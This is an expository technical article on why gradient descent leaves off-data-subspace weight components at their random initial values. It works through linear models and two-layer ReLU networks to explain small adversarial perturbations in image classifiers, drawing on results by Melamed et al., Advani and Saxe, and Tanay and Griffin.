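# Why gradient descent leaves off-manifold directions shaped by initialization

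## Background: weights, training data and directions the data never take

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets from examples. The usual training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. The examples often vary along only some directions in the input space. In images of handwritten digits on a black background, for example, the corner pixels are always dark. The training error then doesn't depend on the weights attached to the unused directions, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Because of these leftover weights, changing an input along an unused direction changes the output, and a small change may be enough to change the network's answer. Researchers study this effect as one possible explanation of adversarial examples, which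 are inputs with slight, deliberate changes that cause a trained network to misclassify them.

### Models, losses and one training step

An input is a list of d numbers, where d is called the ambient dimension. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

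A linear model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results: f(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With two classes, the sign of f(x) gives the predicted label. The weight vector w has as many coordinates as the input, so we can compare its direction with the data.

A two-layer ReLU network combines m such sums:

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + u_m σ(w_m · x), where σ(z) = max(z, 0).

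Each term is a neuron. The function σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is therefore "active", meaning it contributes to the output, only when wᵢ · x is positive. The vectors wᵢ form the first layer, which is fully connected because every neuron takes in every input coordinate. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove their results for this network in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They train only the first layer and fix each uᵢ at 1/√m or −1/√m, with the sign chosen at random.

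A loss measures how wrong the model is on the training set. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) uses the squared loss, half the average of (f(x) − g)² over the training examples, where g is the target. Melamed and colleagues use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the network's output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. This loss falls as q grows but never reaches zero.

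One step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − η ∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss and η, the step size, is a small positive number. If a model has one weight, w = 1, and the only training example is x = 2 with target 6, the prediction is 2 and the error is −4. The derivative of ½(wx − 6)² with respect to w is the error times x, which is −8. With η = 0.1, one step raises the weight to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. Stochastic gradient descent follows the same rule but computes the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step.

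Programs normally draw each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation is the initialization scale, β. Melamed and colleagues take β = 1/√d as the standard choice for the first layer, where d is the ambient dimension. For MNIST that is 1/28, or about 0.036. Each weight vector has d weights, so its starting length is about 1 whatever the value of d.

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For a linear model it is w. For the two-layer network it is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, so it includes whatever remains of the starting values in those wᵢ. A large input gradient suggests fragility but doesn't prove it, since the slope may flatten out before the label changes.

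The direct test is to search for a change to the input that changes the label. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial perturbation as a small, specific change to the input that changes the output significantly. An attacker makes the perturbation as short as possible while still reaching the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. The flip distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The search can also be restricted to an allowed set of directions, as it is for off-manifold flip distances.

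Paiton and colleagues measured how many such directions an ordinary classifier has. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on through fifty directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and for networks without robustness training the changes became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. The boundary was also close along most random combinations of these directions. Small changes that flip the label therefore fill a sizeable subspace around each image. The experiment did not distinguish changes that follow the data from changes that leave it.

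### Span, tangent and normal directions

The span of a training set is the set of all weighted sums of its inputs, and it is the smallest linear subspace that contains them. The data subspace, P, is a linear subspace that contains every training input. P is the span unless there is a reason to choose a larger subspace. Its orthogonal complement, P⊥, consists of all directions at right angles to P. The off-subspace dimension, ℓ, is the number of independent directions in P⊥, so P has d − ℓ independent directions.

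Every vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a part in P and a part in P⊥. The P⊥ part is zero for every training input but almost always nonzero for a randomly drawn weight vector. In a first-layer weight vector, the P⊥ part is the frozen component.

A linear subspace always passes through the origin, so if all the inputs lie on a flat sheet that does not, their span has one more dimension than the sheet.

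A manifold is a set that may curve but looks flat up close, like the surface of a ball. At each point it has tangent directions, which run along it, and normal directions, which are perpendicular to all the tangent directions. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images and similar data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An off-manifold perturbation moves an input away from this manifold.

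The tangent space at one data point can have fewer dimensions than the span of the whole dataset. For example, the circle of points (cos t, sin t, 0, …, 0) in 100 dimensions has 1 tangent direction and 99 normal directions at each point. The circle spans a plane, which leaves 98 directions that the data never take. The remaining normal direction is the radius. At the point (1, 0, 0, …, 0) the radius is normal to the circle, but a quarter of the way round the same direction is tangent. Data elsewhere on the circle vary along this direction, so gradient descent adjusts the weights along it.

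A curve can have only one tangent direction at each point and still span the whole space. For example, any 100 distinct nonzero points on the curve (t, t², t³, …, t¹⁰⁰) span all 100 dimensions, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

Melamed and colleagues prove their result for data on a flat subspace, where the tangent space is the same everywhere. They explicitly leave open the question of when a small adversarial perturbation exists perpendicular to the tangent space of a curved manifold.

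Papers differ on whether "off-manifold" means orthogonal to the span of the training inputs. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) models the data as several clusters that share the same few signal directions, each with its own random shift. It calls directions orthogonal to the signal off-manifold. But the shifts have components in those directions, so the training inputs do too, and an off-manifold attack in this sense need not be orthogonal to their span.

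### The claim and its conditions

When every training input lies in a subspace P, gradient descent leaves the component of each first-layer weight vector in P⊥ at its random initial value. The trained network therefore responds to input changes in P⊥ through these untrained components.

The reason is short: each update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, and no such sum has a part in P⊥. He and colleagues show it first for linear regression, where the slope in the unused directions after training equals the slope at the start. The claim rests on several premises, any of which may fail in practice:

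- The data lie exactly in P. One training input with a small component outside it is enough to produce some gradient there.
- Training stops after a finite time. Under the logistic loss the trained part of the weights can go on growing, and the frozen part then makes up less and less of the whole.
- The optimizer is plain gradient descent, full or stochastic. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, shrinks every weight at each step, including those that the data leave alone, and optimizers that rescale each coordinate separately can turn the update out of the span.
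- The first layer is fully connected. A convolutional layer applies one small filter all over the image, so what counts for it is the span of the image patches.
- The weights start from random values. A start from zero would leave nothing in P⊥, and a network with earlier training on other data brings along whatever that training put there.

### How flat image data are

Principal component analysis (PCA) directly tests whether a dataset lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and continues until it has found all d directions. Each direction's variance is an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. If the data lay exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, every variance after the first k would be zero.

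Melamed and colleagues ran PCA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the first 86 of 784 components account for 90% of the variance and the first 153 for 95%. On CIFAR-10, the first 98 of 3,072 components account for 90% and the first 216 for 95%, a smaller fraction of the components than on MNIST. They conclude that projecting either dataset onto a much lower-dimensional linear subspace loses little information.

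The theorem applies to directions outside the span of the training data, which means that no training input has any component along them. CIFAR-10's low-variance directions don't meet this condition. When its directions are ranked by variance, the last 5% of the variance is spread over 2,856 of them. An average one of these carries about 250 times less variance than an average one among the first 216, so the data's spread along it is roughly 16 times smaller, but it is not zero.

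The variances also decline gradually. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, fitted the CIFAR-10 variances from the 11th component to the 200th and found a nearly perfect power law with slope −1.35. Doubling a component's rank divides its variance by about 2.5, and the variance falls by a factor of about 50 over the fitted range. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, report the same general shape for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three other image collections: about ten large variances, a long power-law stretch, then a tail of small ones. Along the power-law stretch, any cut-off between "used" and "unused" directions is a matter of choice.

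The directions in which images vary little are combinations of many pixels, so they are hard to detect from the variances of single pixels. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports that in photographs of faces, individual pixels have comparable variances across the whole image, even though the PCA variances decay roughly as a power law.

MNIST does have some directions that the data never take. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. The premise holds exactly for these pixels, so ℓ is at least 65. Treating every component after the 153rd as empty would give a much larger count of 631.

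Having too few examples can also make the data exactly flat in some directions, because n inputs span at most n dimensions. A colour photograph of 320 × 320 pixels has 307,200 coordinates, so any training set with fewer images than that has no component along some directions. New photographs may well have components along those directions, even though the training data never do.

Estimates of local intrinsic dimension give much smaller numbers than PCA does. They look at small neighbourhoods and ask how many directions the data have there. Local PCA runs the analysis on nearby points only. The other two methods in the table work from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours, since the number of neighbours within a given radius grows faster in a set of higher dimension. Haldar and colleagues give these values:

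| Method | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours | 13.36 | 27.66 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.90 | 31.65 |

The methods even rank datasets differently by dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators. On MNIST images of the digit 1, seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, two for the camera and one for the light, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

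The order of magnitude is more reliable. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports a maximum-likelihood estimate near 10 for synthetic dog pictures that had exactly ten free inputs. Haldar and colleagues rescaled photographs of dogs and churches from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. This increased the number of coordinates 25-fold, but the local PCA estimate was 12 at every size and the other two estimates rose by less than a tenth.

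But a local estimate counts tangent directions. A dataset with a local dimension of 13 may curve enough to span every coordinate, as the curve in a hundred dimensions does with a local dimension of 1. In that case, no part of the first layer would be frozen.

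## Linear models: why part of the weight vector never moves

When a dataset leaves some directions unused, the consequence is easiest to prove for a linear model. The model f(x) = w · x has only one weight vector, so it has only one frozen component. That component alone determines how the output changes when the input moves off the data subspace.

### Every update is a sum of training inputs

If the loss on a training input x with target y depends on the weights only through the output w · x, its gradient is a multiple of x. Changing the weight wᵢ changes the output by xᵢ times as much, so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is c xᵢ, where c is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Since c is the same for every coordinate, the gradient is cx.

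The choice of loss affects only c. For the squared loss ½(w · x − y)², c is the error w · x − y. For the logistic loss, c is −y/(1 + e^q), where q is again the output times the label.

One step of gradient descent on n examples is therefore

w(t + 1) = w(t) − η(c₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + c_n x⁽ⁿ⁾),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th training input. Each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w, and so does any number of steps together. As Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, put it, the weights stay in w(0) + span(data).

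Now let v be any vector at right angles to every training input. Taking the product of v with both sides of the update gives

v · w(t + 1) = v · w(t) − η(c₁ v · x⁽¹⁾ + … + c_n v · x⁽ⁿ⁾) = v · w(t),

because every product v · x⁽ᵏ⁾ is zero. The part of w that points along v never changes. This is exact at every step, for any step size, whether or not training has converged.

The argument also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which sums over fewer examples at a time, and for momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With momentum, the first step lies in the span of the inputs, and each later step combines the previous step with a new gradient, both of which lie in the span. Gunasekar and colleagues state the momentum result for a start at zero, but this reasoning works for any w(0) as long as there is no momentum at the start. The argument requires each update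 to be a sum of multiples of the inputs, which is not true of weight decay or the optimizer Adam.

The same argument covers models with several outputs, where each output has its own weight vector. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (2025) applies it to a matrix W trained on examples to approximate a linear physical law A. Each training input is a function on a grid, formed as a weighted sum of p + 1 fixed basis functions. The error A − W splits into a part that acts on the span of these functions and a part that acts outside it. Gradient descent leaves the second part constant, and more samples built from the same basis functions can't reduce that part.

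### Gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

With more weights than examples, many weight vectors may fit the data perfectly. If w · x⁽ᵏ⁾ = w′ · x⁽ᵏ⁾ = yₖ for every k, then w − w′ is orthogonal to every training input. All perfect fits therefore have the same component w* in the span of the training inputs and differ only in the orthogonal complement.

Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, use Pythagoras to show which of these solutions gradient descent finds. Write w_P for the part of w in the span and w⊥ for the rest. For any perfect fit w,

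‖w − w(0)‖² = ‖w* − w_P(0)‖² + ‖w⊥ − w⊥(0)‖².

The first term is the same for every perfect fit, and the second is zero for gradient descent because w⊥ never moves. So if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it is the one closest to the starting point.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for every loss whose minimum lies at a single finite output, such as the squared loss or the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss when errors are large. The logistic loss has no such minimum, so the weights keep growing and there is no nearest solution, but w⊥ still stays fixed at every step.

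Researchers usually call this result the "minimum-norm" bias of gradient descent, because a start from zero leads to w*, the shortest perfect fit. A random start leads to w* + w⊥(0), the shortest fit plus the frozen component.

### A case with two weights

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with targets +1 and −1, and the weights start at (0.1, 0.5). Because the second coordinate is zero in both inputs, half the average squared error is ½(w₁ − 1)², which doesn't contain w₂, so the gradient is (w₁ − 1, 0).

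With η = 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between w₁ and 1. The first weight goes from 0.1 to 0.19, then to 0.271, and after fifty steps it is about 0.995. The second weight is still exactly 0.5. Training converges to w = (1, 0.5), which gives the model f(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂.

At the input (1, 0) the output is 1. Lowering the second coordinate by 2 brings the output to zero, and lowering it any further flips the label. If the second weight had started at 2, lowering the coordinate by 0.5 would have brought the output to zero. The table compares three initializations.

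| Start of w₂ | Weights after training | Output at (1, 0) | Flip distance in the unused coordinate | Flip distance in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

All three models fit the training set perfectly, and they agree on every input whose second coordinate is zero. The differences in the last two columns come entirely from the starting value of w₂.

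### Flip distance in many dimensions

Adding any vector z from P⊥ to an input changes the output by w⊥ · z. For a given length of z, the change is largest when z points along w⊥ or directly against it, where its size is ‖w⊥‖ ‖z‖. The flip distance within P⊥ is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w⊥‖. The most effective direction is the same for every input of a given class, so one perturbation can flip many of them.

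Random initialization makes ‖w⊥‖ predictable. The frozen component has ℓ independent coordinates with standard deviation β, so its squared length averages ℓβ² and its length is close to β√ℓ. For Gaussian starting weights, this holds whatever ℓ-dimensional subspace P⊥ projects onto. The length typically deviates from β√ℓ by about 9% for ℓ = 65 and just over 1% for ℓ = 3,000. If the model's output on an input is 1, a perturbation of length about 1/(β√ℓ) can therefore flip the output's sign.

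With the standard scale β = 1/√d, this distance is √(d/ℓ). It is 1.4 when the data leave half the directions unused and close to 1 when they leave almost all unused. Inputs whose entries are of order 1 have a length of about √d, which is 28 for d = 784 and 55 for d = 3,072. Without a frozen component, the flip distance could be as large as the length of the input, because a weight vector of length 1/√d can produce an output of 1 on an input of length √d. The frozen component reduces that distance from √d to about 1. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by 0.018.

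*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for attacks with a limit on the change to each coordinate instead of on the total length of the change. For a linear model with data in a k-dimensional subspace and Gaussian starting weights, an attack that changes each coordinate by at most a constant times 1/√(d − k) succeeds on more than 95% of inputs.

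Suggala and colleagues count a flip as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, would give the changed input its old label. There is good reason to keep the old label after a move z in P⊥ because, as Melamed and colleagues point out, such a move takes the input further from the data of both classes. By Pythagoras, a training input at distance D from the original input is at distance √(D² + ‖z‖²) from the changed one.

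The estimate gives a small distance only when ℓ is a large share of d, and the 65 MNIST pixels that are always black are too few. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a linear model with targets +1 and −1 starts at β = 1/28. The frozen component on these pixels has length 0.29, so the flip distance for an output of 1 is about 3.5. But an attacker can only brighten a black pixel, and only about half of the 65 pixels have weights whose sign makes this useful. Turning that half fully white shifts the output by about 0.93 on average, slightly too little to flip the label.

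### Directions missing from the sample or from the whole distribution

A direction may be missing from a training set only because the set is small, as with a few thousand large photographs. New inputs then have components along that direction, so the part of the weight vector that training never changed affects ordinary predictions. Researchers noticed this problem long before anyone studied adversarial examples.

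Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analyse a linear "student" with weights w that learns from the outputs of a linear "teacher" with weights u. They rotate the coordinates so that each axis r is a principal direction of the training inputs, and write aᵣ for the amount of input along it (the sum of squares, divided by the number of inputs coordinates). With vᵣ = uᵣ − wᵣ for the student's error and λ for the strength of the weight decay, learning follows

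dvᵣ/dt = −(aᵣ + λ)vᵣ + λuᵣ,

up to a constant that sets the speed. Outside the span, aᵣ is zero. Without weight decay the right-hand side is then zero too, and the error keeps its starting value forever. With weight decay the equation reduces to dwᵣ/dt = −λwᵣ, so the leftover weight shrinks as e^(−λt).

Krogh and Hertz picture the perfect fits as a valley in the error surface. Gradient descent stops where it first reaches the valley floor, while a very small weight decay then moves the weights along the floor to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. They state that this solution is the best on average. If the teacher's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, zero is the best guess for a weight that the data don't determine, and any other guess adds its own square to the expected error.

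They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English words. Their network had about 8,400 weights and a hidden layer of 40 units, and they trained it on 400 to 5,000 words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 test words and lowered the share of wrong phonemes by less. But weight decay also reduces how closely a model fits noise in its targets, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from removing leftover starting weights.

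Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculate how much error the starting weights add. Their student sees n random Gaussian inputs with d coordinates each, scaled to an expected squared length of 1, and α = n/d. The teacher's weights have variance σ_w², the student's starting weights have variance σ₀², and the targets contain noise of variance σ_ε². After training for a time t, the average squared error on new inputs is

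E(t) = (1/d) Σᵢ [(σ_w² + σ₀²)e^(−2aᵢt/τ) + (σ_ε²/aᵢ)(1 − e^(−aᵢt/τ))²] + σ_ε²,

where τ sets the speed of learning and aᵢ is now the plain sum of squared inputs along direction i. The first term in the brackets is the remaining distance between the student's weights and the teacher's, and it shrinks with training. The second is the noise that the student has fitted, and it grows. Where aᵢ is zero, the second term vanishes and the first stays at σ_w² + σ₀² however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, they make up a fraction 1 − α of the total.

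For low noise and well-tuned regularization, the formula simplifies to

E ≈ (σ_w² + σ₀²)(1 − α) + σ_ε² when α < 1.

When α is greater than 1, the error is about σ_ε²α/(α − 1) and does not depend on the starting weights. With half as many examples as coordinates and starting weights as large as the teacher's, the error is σ_w² + σ_ε², the same as that of a model that always predicts zero. Starting from zero halves the σ_w² term. The other half remains for any starting weights because the training inputs carry no information about the teacher's weights in the frozen subspace.

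Advani and Saxe checked the formula for E(t) against simulations with d = 300 and found excellent agreement. Those simulations started from zero weights, so they did not test the σ₀ term. *Minnorm training* (2018) comes closer to testing it, using multilayer linear networks trained on too few examples. Under ordinary gradient descent, the final test error depended on the scale of the starting weights. An algorithm designed to find the smallest weights that fit the data reached the same error from every scale. It eventually performed as well as a network with the frozen part removed, which suggests that the frozen part caused the difference.

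Inspecting individual weights usually won't reveal a frozen component, because all the weights typically change during training (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020, the published version of the 2017 paper). The fixed part appears only after rotating the weights to the principal directions of the inputs. Pixels that are black in every MNIST image are an exception, since each is an unused direction by itself.

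When a direction is missing from the whole distribution, test inputs have no component along it either. Then w⊥ · x = 0 for every test input, so a model whose weight vector has a frozen component of length 100 makes the same predictions as a model with none on any test set from that distribution, however large.

He and colleagues separate two sources of error for an input x slightly off the data subspace P. The first is the model's error at the point of P nearest x, which ordinary testing measures. The second is the change in output between that point and x, which is at most the slope in the off-subspace directions times the distance from P. For a linear model, this slope has length ‖w⊥‖. They assume that the correct answer depends only on the coordinates within P, so the correct value of w⊥ is zero and everything the random start left there is error. In the small-sample case, zero is only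 the best available guess.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the same fragility geometrically. The decision boundary of a linear model is a flat surface perpendicular to w. Suppose w starts in the data subspace and turns by an angle θ towards a direction in which the data have no variance, while keeping its length. If the boundary's offset is also scaled by cos θ, every output on the data is multiplied by cos θ. No output changes sign, so every input keeps its label. But the distance from each input to the boundary also shrinks by the factor cos θ, approaching zero as θ approaches a right angle. In the two-weight example, a frozen weight of 0.5 tilts the boundary by 27 degrees, and a frozen weight of 2 tilts it by 63 degrees.

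When the data vary only slightly along a direction, tilting the decision boundary along it changes few labels. In Tanay and Griffin's Gaussian example, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the inputs.

This shows that a tilt can have almost no effect on classification accuracy, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which choose the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. They measured the tilt as the angle between w and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularization, the angle was about 5% of a right angle. With weak regularization, it was 92%, and the training error was close to zero while the test error had begun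 to rise.

The weight vector tilted towards directions of low variance but never towards exactly flat ones, because a tilt along a flat direction doesn't help fit any training example. The tilt in these experiments therefore came from overfitting. A linear SVM's weight vector is built from training inputs and contains nothing from a random start. Gradient descent from random weights also produces a tilt along the flat directions, even without overfitting.

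One of their experiments shows that high test accuracy doesn't rule out such a tilt. They rescaled the digits so that every principal component had the same variance (whitening). Some components should have had zero variance, but rounding errors had left traces, which the rescaling magnified enormously. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, yet a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels was enough to flip its answer.

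Tanay and Griffin also reject the idea that high dimension alone makes linear models fragile. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and retrained the SVM, the perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the length of the images. By contrast, with β = 1/√d the length of a frozen component never rises much above 1, so when enlargement mostly adds unused directions, the flip distance for an output of 1 stays near 1 while the images grow longer.

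Another of their datasets has two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave nearly equal weight to all the pixels on the right and almost none to those on the left. To flip the SVM's answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, a change of length 35.

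Gradient descent from a random start would give a different result on the same images. The 5,000 pixels on the right always change together, so the images vary along only one direction in those pixels and leave 4,999 unused. With β = 1/100, the part of the weight vector in the unused directions, which training never changes, has length 0.71. Moving an image a distance of 1.4 along it is enough to flip the sign of an output of 1. Since brightness can't go below black or above white, an attacker can use only about half of these pixels, which raises the distance to about 2. Each of those pixels then changes by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the right half still looks black or white.

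## Two-layer ReLU networks: a large gradient and a label flip off the data subspace

A linear model has one frozen component, and moving an input against it lowers the output at a constant rate until the label flips. A two-layer ReLU network has a frozen component in each of its m neurons. At any given input, some neurons are inactive and the others have output weights of different signs, and each neuron may switch on or off as the input moves. So the frozen components might cancel, or the output might level off before the label changes. Melamed and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) rule out cancellation for networks of any width, but rule out levelling off only for networks with very few neurons.

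### The frozen components stay random

The two-layer ReLU network N(x) has first-layer weights initialized from a Gaussian with variance 1/d and fixed output weights uᵢ of 1/√m or −1/√m. The training inputs must lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, but there can be any number of them, arranged in any way within P, with any labels. Training can stop at any step.

The freezing argument for linear models carries over neuron by neuron. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on an example (x, y) with respect to wᵢ is

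y L′(yN(x)) uᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x,

where L′ is the derivative of the logistic loss and σ′ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. As in the linear case, this is a multiple of x at every step, so it has no part in P⊥. Write wᵢ = pᵢ + ŵᵢ, where pᵢ lies in P and ŵᵢ lies in P⊥. Training changes pᵢ and leaves ŵᵢ exactly where it started.

Training also leaves the frozen components ŵᵢ independent of everything else, which we need in order to calculate with them afterwards. For any x in P, wᵢ · x = pᵢ · x, because ŵᵢ is orthogonal to x. The network's outputs on the training data, the set of active neurons and the size of every update therefore depend only on the pᵢ, the output weights and the data. A Gaussian vector with equal variance in all directions has independent components in P and P⊥, so the ŵᵢ are independent of all of these. Training the network first and drawing the ŵᵢ afterwards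 would give the same distribution of trained networks.

In particular, the set of neurons active at an input x₀ in P is independent of the ŵᵢ, provided x₀ is chosen without looking at them, so knowing which neurons are active doesn't change the distribution of their frozen components. These components also freeze under other starting distributions, but the independence may fail. For example, if each coordinate starts from a uniform distribution, the parts in P and P⊥ are uncorrelated but in general not independent.

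Melamed and colleagues simplify the calculation by rotating the problem so that P becomes the span of the first d − ℓ coordinate axes. If the inputs and starting weights rotate together, every gradient step rotates with them and the outputs stay the same. Rotation also leaves the distribution of the starting weights unchanged. So they only need to prove each result for data whose last ℓ coordinates are zero, where ŵᵢ is the last ℓ coordinates of wᵢ.

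### How large the off-subspace gradient is

The component of the input gradient at x₀ in P⊥ is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. If k of the m neurons are active, each of the ℓ coordinates of this component is a sum of k independent Gaussians, each with variance 1/(md), so the coordinate has variance k/(md). The expected squared length of the off-subspace gradient is therefore kℓ/(md).

A sum of ℓ squared Gaussians rarely falls far below its average. A standard tail bound gives a probability of at most e^(−ℓ/16) that it falls below half. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights, the off-subspace gradient at x₀ therefore has length at least

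√(kℓ / (2md)).

The frozen components are random vectors in many dimensions, so they are nearly orthogonal and don't cancel when added. The length of a sum of k such vectors grows like √k. The output weights shrink as 1/√m, so widening the network doesn't change the bound if the same fraction of neurons is active.

If inputs are the size of MNIST images (d = 784) and lie exactly in a 32-dimensional subspace, then ℓ = 752. With half the neurons active, the bound is √(752/3,136), or about 0.49, and the probability of a smaller gradient is below 10⁻²⁰. The gradient's typical length is √2 times the bound, about 0.69, compared with 0.98 for the frozen component of a linear model with the same d and ℓ.

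The bound is weaker when there are fewer unused directions. For the 65 pixels that are black in every MNIST image, it drops to 0.14 and has up to a 1.7% chance of failing. It also drops when few neurons are active, to 0.07 with ℓ = 752 again and one neuron in a hundred active. The theorem doesn't predict k, which depends on how training changed the pᵢ.

### Why a steep slope may not flip the label

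If the slope stayed at 0.49, an output of 1 would reach zero after a move of length 2.0, which is short compared with a typical input length of 28. But the slope of a ReLU network can change along the way. For example, suppose a single neuron with a positive output weight, N(x) = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), is trained on data with x₂ = 0. At (1, 0) the output is 1. Lowering x₂ by 2 brings it to zero, as in the linear model with the same weights. Lowering x₂ further switches the neuron off, so the output stays at zero. Multiplying the weights by 1,000 makes the slope 1,000 times steeper, but the output still never becomes negative.

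A lemma in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that a label flip also depends on how much the gradient changes along the step. If f were linear, moving against the gradient by 2|f(x)| divided by the gradient's length would take f(x) to −f(x). The error of this linear prediction is at most 2|f(x)| times the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance. If the gradient changes by less than half its length, the error is less than |f(x)| and the sign must flip. In the one-neuron example the gradient drops to zero, a relative change of 1, so the condition fails.

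The change in a ReLU network's gradient depends on how many neurons switch. In a network with entirely random weights, the values wᵢ · x₀ follow a bell curve, and few of them are close to zero. With d = 784 and an input of length 28, each neuron has at most a 13% chance of switching after a fixed move of length 1, according to Bubeck and colleagues' bound. Training on arbitrary data could leave many of these values close to zero, so that a small move would switch many neurons.

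### One direction for every input

Melamed and colleagues get around this by choosing a direction in which switching can only help. Let sᵢ be the sign of uᵢ, and form the signed sum of the frozen components of all m neurons, active or not:

v = s₁ŵ₁ + … + s_mŵ_m.

The perturbation is z = −αv if the network predicts +1 at x₀ and z = αv if it predicts −1, where α > 0.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the data vary only in x₁, and the network has two neurons:

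N(x) = (σ(2x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₃)) / √2.

The frozen components are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the coordinates (x₂, x₃), so v = (1, −1). At (1, 0, 0), the neurons have values 2 and 1, and the output is 0.71. Moving to (1, −α, α) lowers the value of the neuron with the positive output weight by α and raises the other by α. The two values are equal at α = 0.5, after a move of length 0.71, and any larger α flips the label.

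In general the frozen components overlap slightly. For a prediction of +1, the perturbation changes the input to neuron i by

wᵢ · z = −α(sᵢ‖ŵᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} sⱼ ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ).

The trained part pᵢ drops out because z lies in P⊥. The term with ‖ŵᵢ‖² comes from the neuron's own frozen component and has size about αℓ/d. It lowers the pre-activations of neurons with positive output weights and raises those of neurons with negative ones. The remaining sum comes from chance overlaps with the other m − 1 frozen components. Its typical size is α√(ℓ(m − 1))/d, and it can have either sign.

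When ℓ is large enough compared with m, every neuron's own term outweighs the overlaps. Neurons with positive output weights then can't contribute more than before, and any that switch off contribute nothing. Inactive neurons with negative output weights may switch on, which lowers the output further. No switch raises the output, so the argument holds however many neurons switch.

The neurons that are certain to lower the output are those already active with negative output weights. Call their number k_y. For a prediction of −1 the roles reverse, so in general k_y counts the neurons active at x₀ whose output weights have the opposite sign to the prediction. Under the width condition discussed below, each of them rises by at least αℓ/(4d), and each has an output weight of size 1/√m. The output therefore falls by at least k_yαℓ/(4d√m). Choosing

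α = 8√m d |N(x₀)| / (ℓ k_y)

makes this fall equal to 2|N(x₀)|, which takes the output from N(x₀) to −N(x₀) or beyond.

The length of v is at most √(2mℓ/d) with high probability. Multiplying by α gives the bound on the perturbation:

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k_y) · √(d/ℓ).

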